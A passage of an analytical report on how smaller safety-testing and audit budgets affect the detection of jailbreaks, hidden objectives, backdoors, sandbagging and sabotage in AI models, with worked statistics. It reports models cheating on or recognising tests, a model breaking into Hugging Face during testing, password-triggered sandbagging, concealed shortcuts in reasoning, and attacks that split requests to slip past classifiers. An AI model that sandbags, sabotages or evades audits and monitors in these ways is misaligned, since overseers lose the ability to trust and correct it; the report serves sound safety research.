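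The complaints continued. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had days instead of weeks before a release. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use kept them from running large evaluations. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, linked these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them.

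The hardest tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying the details of one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. If a developer keeps only the easy tests, on which leading models already score highly, it learns little about what its newest model can do.

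More testing time before release wouldn't solve every problem. Chan says models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before the usual testing period begins. In a recent case reported by Axios, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing.

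Testers' access matters as well as their time, because greater access can make a short test more productive. In an account of its external testing, OpenAI says it has given testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the models' written reasoning. Against the MELON defence on one model, the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Testers who don't know how the safeguards work will therefore tend to find fewer weaknesses in the same number of days.

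In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for a pilot programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme and considers the organisations credible. OpenAI says the programme fulfils a separate commitment it made under the White House Accord. Although it falls short of the pledge, the programme adds to outside testing rather than cutting it.

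These reports are good evidence that some testers have had much less time than GPT-4's testers did. They are much weaker evidence about how many flaws those testers missed as a result, because none compares a long and a short test of the same model.

### Estimating what the testers missed

A developer can learn something about undiscovered flaws from its existing test results. Which calculation to use depends on whether the testers found nothing, found several flaws, or measured how close each request came to causing a failure.

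#### When the testers find nothing

If a model fails on a share *p* of requests, the chance that *n* random, independent tests show no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the earlier formula for repeated attempts. The largest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 requests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. If the developer cuts the test to 30 requests and still sees no failures, the limit rises to almost 10%. The observed failure rate is zero in both cases, so the developer should always publish the limit with it.

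A limit of 1% would still allow up to 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 rewordings each of ten requests, and the rewordings make little difference, the developer has effectively run only about ten tests, and the limit is 26%. If the judge notices only half of the failures, the limit for 300 independent tests doubles to 2%.

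A similar rule applies to time. If experts search for *T* hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and their chance of success is the same in every hour, the average time to find one is probably at least *T*/3. Forty hours without success support a minimum of about 13 hours, and four hours support a minimum of only 80 minutes. To show that a new model is at least as hard to break as the system that took AISI seven hours, testers would need to search for about 21 hours without success.

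The rule of three is less reliable against attackers because they don't choose requests at random. Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases for prompt injection, and the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini without an added defence. The rule would put the failure rate at no more than about 4%, but only for that attack, and the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. Similarly, the limit based on hours holds only for attackers who search as the testers did, and 100 attackers who search for ten hours each have 1,000 hours in total.

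#### When two teams find different flaws

If the testers do find flaws, the overlap between two teams' findings can help show how many remain. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and another, working separately, finds 15, with six flaws on both lists. The second team found six of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 must be 30% of the total, so there are 50 flaws. In general,

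estimated total = (first team's flaws × second team's flaws) ÷ flaws found by both

which here is 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50. The teams found 29 different flaws between them (20 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 21 remain unseen.

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap. If the teams had found five of the same flaws, the estimated total would be 60, and with seven it would be about 43. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 50 to 47, with a 95% range from the 29 flaws already found to about 67.

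If the developer keeps only the first team, it finds 20 flaws instead of 29. It also loses the overlap, so it can no longer estimate how many it missed. Keeping both teams but halving what each can find isn't much better. The first team would find about ten flaws and the second about eight, with an expected overlap of one or two. An overlap of one gives an estimate of 80 flaws in total, while two gives 40. About one time in seven there would be no overlap, and the formula would give no estimate.

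The method also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 20 obvious flaws that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 obscure ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 22 flaws and they share about 16, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of about 30. The teams have found about 28 between them, so it looks as if only two remain, when about 72 do. The estimate is also too low if both teams use the same attack tools and so miss the same flaws. If the teams deliberately work on different domains, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

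With determined attackers, the estimate of unseen flaws is likely to be too low. The flaws that both teams miss are mostly obscure, but an attacker who uses a different method may find them easily. A small estimate is therefore a weak reason to stop testing, though a large one is still a good reason to continue.

#### When rare failures leave traces

A test can also give a warning before any failure occurs. If a request has a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful answer, the model will almost certainly refuse in a single test, but the developer may still be able to measure that probability. Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than the testers tried.

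They start by estimating the chance of failure, *p*, for each test request. If they can see the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word, they can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly. Otherwise, they have to ask for many answers to the same request and count the harmful ones, which costs much more. They then take the ten requests with the highest *p* and fit a curve showing how the highest value grows with the number of requests:

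−ln *p*(*n*) = *A* × *n*⁻ᵈ

Here *p*(*n*) is the level that about one request in *n* exceeds, so it approximates the worst of *n* requests. *A* and *d* are constants fitted to the data. The formula comes from extreme value statistics, which researchers also use to study floods and other rare events.

Suppose about one request in 100 has a *p* above 0.01%, and about one in 1,000 has a *p* above 0.1%. The left side of the formula then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 requests should have a *p* of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%. A developer that checked only whether each answer was harmful would probably have seen no failures in its first 1,000 tests.

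The team tested the method on Claude models, using simulated requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. Some errors were very large, so the forecast is better for spotting a growing risk than for setting a precise safety limit.

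In one experiment, cutting the test set from 1,000 requests to 100 made the forecasts only slightly worse. The typical error in forecasting how often a request would exceed a chosen level of *p* rose from a factor of about six to about seven. Putting less effort into measuring *p* for each request would be riskier, since the whole method depends on that measurement. In a more realistic test, which looked for any useful instructions instead of one exact answer, the team needed at least 100 answers for each request.

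The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a small budget. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could generate attack requests with either a cheap model or a better but more expensive one. Using the forecasts to choose gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was most often better. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

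Jones and colleagues assume that later requests come from the same pool as the tested ones, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who adapt. An attacker with a new technique may produce requests with a much higher *p* than the fitted curve predicts. A developer could make the forecast more relevant by applying the method to requests from its strongest adaptive attack, but the forecast would still cover only attackers who use similar techniques. The researchers also forecast over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

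## What happens when the search for hidden objectives is cut

If an audit of a real model finds no hidden objective, the auditors can't tell whether they missed something or there was nothing to find. Most of the evidence about smaller audits therefore comes from models with planted flaws.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a game in which the model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored answers. They had also trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

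If each team had a 75% chance of finding the objective and the teams failed independently, the chance that at least one of four would find it is 99.6%. A developer that used only one team would lower that chance by about 25 percentage points. But the 75% rate comes from only four teams, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also couldn't repeat the search with fewer hours, because by then they knew the answer.

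AI auditors can repeat a game because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that investigates a model by talking to it, searching its training data and inspecting its internal workings. In the game from Marks and colleagues, a single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent's main weakness was fixing on an early idea and not looking elsewhere. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

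This is one of the few direct comparisons of a larger and a smaller audit of the same model. A developer that could do only one run would lose about 70% of the pooled audit's chance of success. However, the comparison has only two points, and the pooled audit also had an extra stage that combined the findings. The gain is also smaller than independent runs would give. If each run had a separate 13% chance of success and somebody always recognised a correct answer, four runs would reach 43% and ten would reach 75%. Probably either many runs made the same mistakes or the correct answer got lost among the wrong ones. Either way, cutting the number of runs from, say, 40 to 20 might reduce the chance of success only slightly.

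Anthropic also found that the tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning this game, so an outside auditor who could only talk to the model would have been at a serious disadvantage however long the audit lasted. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, which may make the success rates unrepresentative.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and looked for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Without that reviewer, the developer would not have a finding.

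### Tools and repeated runs

AuditBench, the collection of 56 models introduced earlier, is large enough to show which tools an audit can do without. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model being audited, and it usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

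| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports from an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper AI that starts the model's answers in many ways | 51.6% |
| A helper AI that has the model write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper AI that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

Removing the best tool would lower the success rate by 22.5 percentage points, while removing the honesty tool would raise it by 13. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted its time on them. The automated reports lowered the average but were still useful for some behaviours. With them, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes at finding models that withhold information to protect animals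 fell from 60 to 37. Someone cutting the budget based only on averages would drop the reports and lose much of the chance of catching deference to mistaken users.

The agent had a tool that let it have the model continue raw text, but the large gains came only when a helper AI wrote many varied inputs for it. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, in two thirds of the runs it never used the tool. An audit that keeps its software but loses the people who make the software usable may therefore lose most of the benefit.

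The average also depends heavily on how the flaw got into the model. The most useful tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from demonstrations, followed by the stronger training against confession. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. If real hidden objectives resemble these harder cases, cutting the tools would make little difference because they weren't finding much. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which models are the best guide to future systems.

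Every run had the same token allowance, so AuditBench doesn't measure the effect of a shorter audit, but its repeated runs allow a rough estimate of the effect of fewer audits. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs using conversation alone. If that is the true rate, four independent runs have a 23% chance of at least one success, and 16 runs have a 64% chance. The agent found the animal-protection behaviour in 60 of 64 runs, so at least one of four runs is practically certain to find it. Cutting the runs from 16 to four would therefore lower the chance of success by about 40 percentage points in the hard case, with almost no change in the easy one.

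When a helper AI wrote the start of the model's answers, the agent found the scepticism about regulation in 15 of 16 runs, so one run with that tool was more likely to find it than 16 runs without the tool. Sixteen runs also produce up to 160 guesses, and in a real audit somebody has to work out which are true.

### Too little time to finish

An audit can also fail by accusing a harmless model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for both kinds of error. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. The researchers split into two teams of three or four people. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits, such as switching languages, that could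 make them look suspicious.

The second team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them. It then had another 80 person-hours when it could also train them on a few correct answers to see whether their performance jumped. The table shows the probability the team assigned to each model sandbagging. To win outright, the team had to give both sandbagging models at least 90% and the others no more than 50%.

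| Model | What it did | After 160 hours | After 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on computer-security exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

After the first stage, the team was right only about Oak, and it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. The first team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. A tool that looks for signs of deception in a model's internals pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but it also raised false alarms, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

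The extra time and access helped with Cedar and Maple, but the team reversed its correct judgment of Oak. It ran out of time before it could train any model on the security exercises, the only tasks on which Oak sandbagged, and it never trained Yew at all. Later analysis suggests that these tests would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew, which might have raised the team's score from two correct models to four. This is clearer in hindsight, but it shows how an unfinished set of tests can leave auditors worse informed about a particular model than they were before.

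The game doesn't let us separate the effect of the extra 80 hours from the effect of being allowed to train the models. Comparing it with the practice game doesn't help. The team did better there with only 40 person-hours, but the first team had made little effort to disguise those models. Hours are comparable only when the flaws are equally well hidden. With ten models and a single team searching, Taylor and colleagues don't offer a general detection rate.

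Training on a single correct answer from the same kind of task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in performance doesn't prove sandbagging. But a developer can use this training to remove possible sandbagging without first proving that it exists. Training on other kinds of task didn't work. Models that sandbag to serve their own objectives might also be harder to fix than ones that respond to a password.

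### Removing a flaw without finding it

A developer could cut the audit and spend the money on more safety training if that training could remove hidden objectives that nobody had found. Hubinger and colleagues tested this idea in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early and influential paper, by planting backdoors in language models and then giving the models ordinary safety training. According to Canale's summary, the backdoors survived best in the largest models, and adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger. Such training could make a later audit harder.

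Canale's pilot measured how much safety training it took to remove a backdoor. He trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to answer with a fixed hostile sentence whenever a prompt contained a trigger. He then trained them on harmless prompts paired with the models' own normal answers. In one version, half of these prompts contained the trigger, as they would if an audit had found it, and in the other, none did. The goal was to reduce the backdoor's success rate to 10% or less on prompts containing the trigger.

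When the training prompts included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed the backdoor only from the three-billion-parameter model. In the two largest models, the backdoor still worked on most triggered prompts at the end of training.

Canale checked the models repeatedly during training, so these results show how the outcome changes with effort. A developer that knows the trigger could cut its training from 4,096 examples to 256 and lose nothing, but cutting to 64 would probably be too much. For a developer that doesn't know the trigger, at least 16 times as much training was still not enough at four of the five sizes. Within this range, safety training was a poor substitute for a search that would have found the trigger.

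The pilot probably makes backdoor removal look harder than it would be in practice, because Canale stored the backdoor in a separate set of weights and froze them. Safety training could counteract the backdoor but couldn't alter it. He also used only one trigger, and he says the results reflect this design and don't show that backdoors become harder to remove as models grow. The results still fit with the sandbagging game, where one example from the right task worked but training on other tasks didn't.

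The same pilot found that correcting visible faults took less compute relative to model size in larger models. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the compute needed to correct stated wishes for power or survival grew more slowly than model size. These measurements don't cover backdoors that the developer hasn't found, but a developer tracking visible faults could reasonably conclude from them that safety needed a smaller share of its budget.

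### From one objective to five

Suppose an audit uses three methods whose chances of detecting a given hidden objective are 40%, 30% and 20%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 34%, so the audit has a 66% chance of detecting it. Without the first method, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

The loss is much larger if the model has several objectives and the audit has to find them all. If the chances of finding each objective are independent, the chance of finding them all is their product, as it was for attack routes. The table gives the results for five objectives.

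| Methods used | Average number found | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.3 | 99.6% | 13% |
| Without the 20% method | 2.9 | 98.7% | 7% |
| Without the 30% method | 2.6 | 97.5% | 4% |
| Without the 40% method | 2.2 | 94.5% | 1.6% |

Dropping the best method lowers the average number of objectives found by a third and the chance of finding all five by almost 90%. The chance of finding at least one hardly changes, so a developer that judges the smaller audit by whether it still finds something will think the cut was harmless. Even before the cut, the audit would miss at least one objective 87% of the time.

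Shortening all three methods can reduce detection as much as dropping one. If each method's chance of success stays constant from hour to hour, halving the time for all three lowers the chance of detecting a given objective from 66% to 42%, while dropping only the best method lowers it to 44%. Halving the time also lowers the chance of finding all five objectives to about 1.3%.

These figures assume that the methods detect objectives independently, but the methods may overlap. If they overlap completely, the 20% method detects only objectives that the 30% method also detects, and the 30% method detects only objectives that the 40% method also detects. The full audit then has a 40% chance of detecting each objective. Dropping the best method lowers that chance to 30%, and dropping either of the others has no effect. AuditBench suggests that the overlap is often only partial, because different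 tools helped with different behaviours.

The objectives may also be easy or hard to find as a group. In AuditBench, the way a model acquired its behaviour strongly affected how often audits succeeded, so five objectives from the same faulty training data might be similarly hard to find. In the extreme case, a method finds all five or none, so the chance of finding them all is the same as for one and falls from 66% to 44% instead of from 13% to 1.6%. A developer that doesn't know how many objectives there are, or how they are related, can't tell which of these drops to expect.

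### What a smaller audit can still do

A partial audit can still be useful without finding every objective, because it can catch crude cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) give good evidence of this in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but didn't train them to hide it from an audit. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

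The two hours of human work were essential, because the automated agent by itself exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The other two saboteurs had average scores much like those of the harmless models, and the agent's summary reports left out clear examples of sabotage. The researcher found these examples by reading the individual conversations with the highest scores.

A few incriminating conversations barely change an average. Suppose a saboteur reveals itself in 0.5% of 2,100 conversations, scoring ten in those and two in the rest. About ten conversations are incriminating, but they raise the average only from 2.00 to 2.04. A developer could halve the number of conversations to save money and still expect about five incriminating ones. With a tenth of the original number, there would be a 35% chance of none. Cutting the two hours of reading would do more harm than halving the conversations,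 at least when the sabotage is this open.

Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated scores would have been enough to identify the saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their harmless models were unusually erratic, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. But real saboteurs might disguise harm as honest mistakes, or behave well whenever they recognised an audit. Two hours of reading might not be enough to detect them, and Cedar went undetected in the sandbagging game despite 160 person-hours of work.

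A partial audit also gives a developer some information when it finds nothing. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has one hidden objective, and the audit never raises false alarms. A clean result from the full three-method audit lowers that estimate to 3.6%. Without the best method, a clean result lowers it to 5.9%. The smaller audit therefore reduces the estimate by about two thirds as much as the full one.

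Canale makes a related point about the share of a model's flaws that a developer has dealt with. If an audit raises no false alarms, its estimate of this share can be too high but never too low. Say a developer has fixed 90 flaws and ten remain hidden, so the true share is 90%. An audit that finds eight of the ten gives 90 ÷ 98, or about 92%, and one that finds only two gives about 98%. Both are valid upper limits, but the audit that finds fewer flaws gives the higher one. Real audits often do raise false alarms, however, as the three wrongly suspected models in the sandbagging game show.

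When a partial audit finds a flaw, the developer can often act on it with little effort, as Canale's known trigger shows. The developer can also use the finding to trace the batch of training data responsible, and perhaps to find other flaws with the same source.

Deterrence is harder to assess, because none of these experiments gave anyone a reason to be deterred. A 44% chance of discovery might discourage an employee from planting a secret loyalty in a model almost as much as a 66% chance would, especially if the penalty were severe. In that case, the deterrent effect would shrink gradually as the audit was cut back. But an audit can't deter an objective that arises by accident in training, and a model that expected an audit might behave well only while the audit lasted.

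### Reading a model's reasoning and internals

Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and another AI can read it at little cost. A developer with a smaller audit budget may be tempted to rely on this check, but a training mistake can make the reasoning much less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

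Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a great improvement. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode shows that the same amount of reading can catch a smaller share of the problems after a change in training. Because the change came from an error and not from a budget cut, it isn't evidence of how detection varies with effort.

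Written reasoning may become less useful even without such mistakes. Anthropic worries about this because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

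The obvious alternative is *interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have improved a good deal, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But Lindsey reports that the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

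AuditBench supports that caution. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for inspecting internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The best conversation-based tools did better overall. However, the AuditBench agent was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the same tools better, as Anthropic's earlier agent did when interpretability helped it win the game from Marks and colleagues. For now, a developer that replaced conversation-based audits with interpretability would lose its more dependable method. If it cut interpretability instead, it would have fewer other ways to audit its models if they stopped writing down what they were doing.

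## When protection falls gradually

Many of the steep losses calculated so far assume an attacker who keeps searching until they find an open route. Most attackers don't have the time and money to do that. If breaking a model costs more than they expect to gain, they stop, and the developer is protected even though some routes are still open. Cutting the safety budget then makes attacks cheaper and more common, but it need not remove the protection all at once.

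### Attackers who give up

Varian put this argument into equations. A defender spends effort *x* and an attacker spends effort *y*, and the chance that the system holds, *P*(*x* − *y*), depends on the difference. Each unit of effort costs the defender *c* and the attacker *d*. A working system is worth *v* to the defender, and a broken one is worth *w* to the attacker. The defender chooses *x* to maximise

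*v* × *P*(*x* − *y*) − *cx*

and the attacker chooses *y* to maximise

*w* × [1 − *P*(*x* − *y*)] − *dy*

In Varian's solution, the outcome depends on the cost-benefit ratios *c*/*v* and *d*/*w*. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can.

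This solution is found by comparing the cost and benefit of a little more effort, so it can leave out a much bigger attack. Suppose the defender spends *x* units of effort and the attacker spends *y*, and the chance of a break is exp(−(*x* − *y*)) until *y* reaches *x*, when it becomes 100%. Effort costs both sides 1 per unit, a working system is worth 100 to the defender, and a broken one is worth 50 to the attacker. The defender spends 4.6 units, which leaves a 1% chance of a break. One unit of attack raises that to 2.7%, a gain worth 0.86 to the attacker, which is less than the unit costs. But two units raise it to 7.4%, a gain worth 3.2 for a cost of 2, and 4.6 units break the system for certain.

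When the defender's effort has diminishing returns, each additional unit of the attacker's effort removes more protection than the last, because the attacker cancels the defender's least valuable effort first. Varian's result is therefore most reliable for attackers who will put in little effort, such as a curious amateur or a criminal with many other targets, and is a poor guide when the attacker is a government with a large budget.

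Even in this model, a single attacker creates a threshold, because they attack only once the price is low enough to be worth paying. Protection falls gradually only if attackers differ in how much they will pay. Suppose their limits range from $10 to $100,000, with equal numbers in each tenfold band. If an attack costs $10,000, a quarter of them would attack. Halving the price raises the share to about a third, and cutting it to $1,000 raises it to a half. If all their limits were between $5,000 and $10,000 instead, halving the price from $10,000 would take the share from none to all.

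The effort an attack requires may also fall more slowly than the safety budget. In adversarial training experiments by Howe and colleagues, halving the defender's compute reduced that effort by less than half, at least for the attacks used in training.

Protection also falls gradually as attackers get more attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model safety from the testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker banned after five would have a 25% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 7% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. With 200 attempts, the chances would be almost 100% and 94%. The safer model's advantage is worth far more when the developer also has staff to spot and ban attackers, so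 cutting those staff wastes some of the money spent on the model.

### When one attacker pays for everyone

The high price of finding a jailbreak loses most of its protective value once someone can share the result. If 1,000 people would each pay $50 for a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find, none of them will spend that much alone, but a seller could spend the $14,000 and take in $50,000. Once a jailbreak is published, everyone else can use it for almost nothing, as with the public jailbreak that Struppek and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

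Automation lowers *d*, the effort each unit of attack takes, for everyone who has the software. People who would never have spent a week searching by hand may let a program do it.

An attacker can also choose another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", lists prices for breaking a model that range from tens of dollars to more than $14,000. If the cheapest model to break can do what the attacker wants, halving the highest price makes no difference to that attacker. The subtitle is too strong for tasks that only the best-defended model can do, because the attacker must then pay that model's price. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, said that models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The gap in ability between the two groups therefore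 matters a great deal in deciding whether weaker safeguards are acceptable on a closed model.

A developer that hosts its own model can limit the damage from sharing by fixing known jailbreaks quickly. A jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find and works for a year costs about $38 per day of use. If the developer fixes it within a week, that rises to $2,000 per day, and if a staff cut stretches the week to two, it drops to $1,000. This part of the protection falls roughly in proportion to the speed of repair. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes from FAR.AI's experience that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

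### Independent and overlapping layers

Most large developers use more than one safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the measures that members of this industry body use or are researching, both in the model and in the system around it. If these safeguards fail independently, the others still work when one is removed.

Three independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks together let through only 0.1%, as in the earlier example. Two filters let through 1%, and one lets through 10%. Removing a filter makes each attack ten times as likely to succeed, but a single filter still stops 90% of attacks. The remaining filters give less protection against persistent attackers. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of getting past three filters at least once, 63% for two and nearly 100% for one.

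It may not matter much how the developer spreads the cut across the filters. If each additional unit of effort reduces a filter's pass rate by the same factor, cutting a third of the effort on all three filters lets 22% of attacks through each one. The combined pass rate is then 1%, the same as after removing one filter completely. Independent layers therefore follow the total-effort rule when the pass rate is measured on a logarithmic scale.

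These results change quickly when filters share a weakness. In the table, each of the three filters still lets 10% of attacks through, but some attacks exploit a weakness that all three share. The filters are independent on all other attacks.

| Attacks that exploit the shared weakness | Pass three filters | Pass two filters | Pass one filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 10% |
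| 5% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared weakness that affects just 1% of attacks makes the three filters together let through about eleven times as many attacks as they would if they were independent. In the lower rows, removing a filter does little harm, but only because the third filter was adding little protection. The percentages also depend on the mix of attacks. Once attackers learn about the shared weakness, they will use it every time, and the three filters will give no protection.

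Using two filters doesn't always provide two layers of protection. To save money, a developer may use a *cascade*, in which a cheap filter checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to a better one. If the cheap filter doesn't flag an attack, the better one never checks it. If the cheap filter fails to flag 1% of attacks and the better one misses 5% of those it receives, about 6% get through. If both filters checked everything, either could block an answer, and their misses were independent, only 0.05% would get through.

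### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures on layers of this kind. Its Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that check for dangerous content, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a set of written rules, the "constitution". In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked each request and a second checked the answer as the model wrote it. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% of attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The model's own refusal training had stopped only 14% of these prompts, so removing the classifiers would have lost most of the protection.

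Human testers also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None found a universal jailbreak that made it answer most of the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The later version added about 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack found in further testing. One hid the request from the first classifier, and the other disguised the answer from the second. Because neither classifier examined the whole exchange, the request and answer could each look harmless even when they were plainly dangerous together. The attacks also damaged the model's abilities by varying amounts, so an attacker who got through would have received less capable help. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science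 questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

The team then built three new systems. The first used a single classifier that reads the request and the answer together, and the second used a cascade of two such classifiers. The third, intended for everyday use, replaced the first stage of the cascade with a *probe*, a very simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines their scores.

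Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts a jailbreak as serious if it drew answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives. The running costs are relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the older two-classifier design.

| System | Running cost | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
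|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Running costs fell by more than 96% between the first system and the last, with no sign of weaker protection. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell from 18.7 to 5.1 per million attempts, but the counts are so small that a gap at least this large in the newer system's favour would appear about 15% of the time even if the two systems were equally secure.

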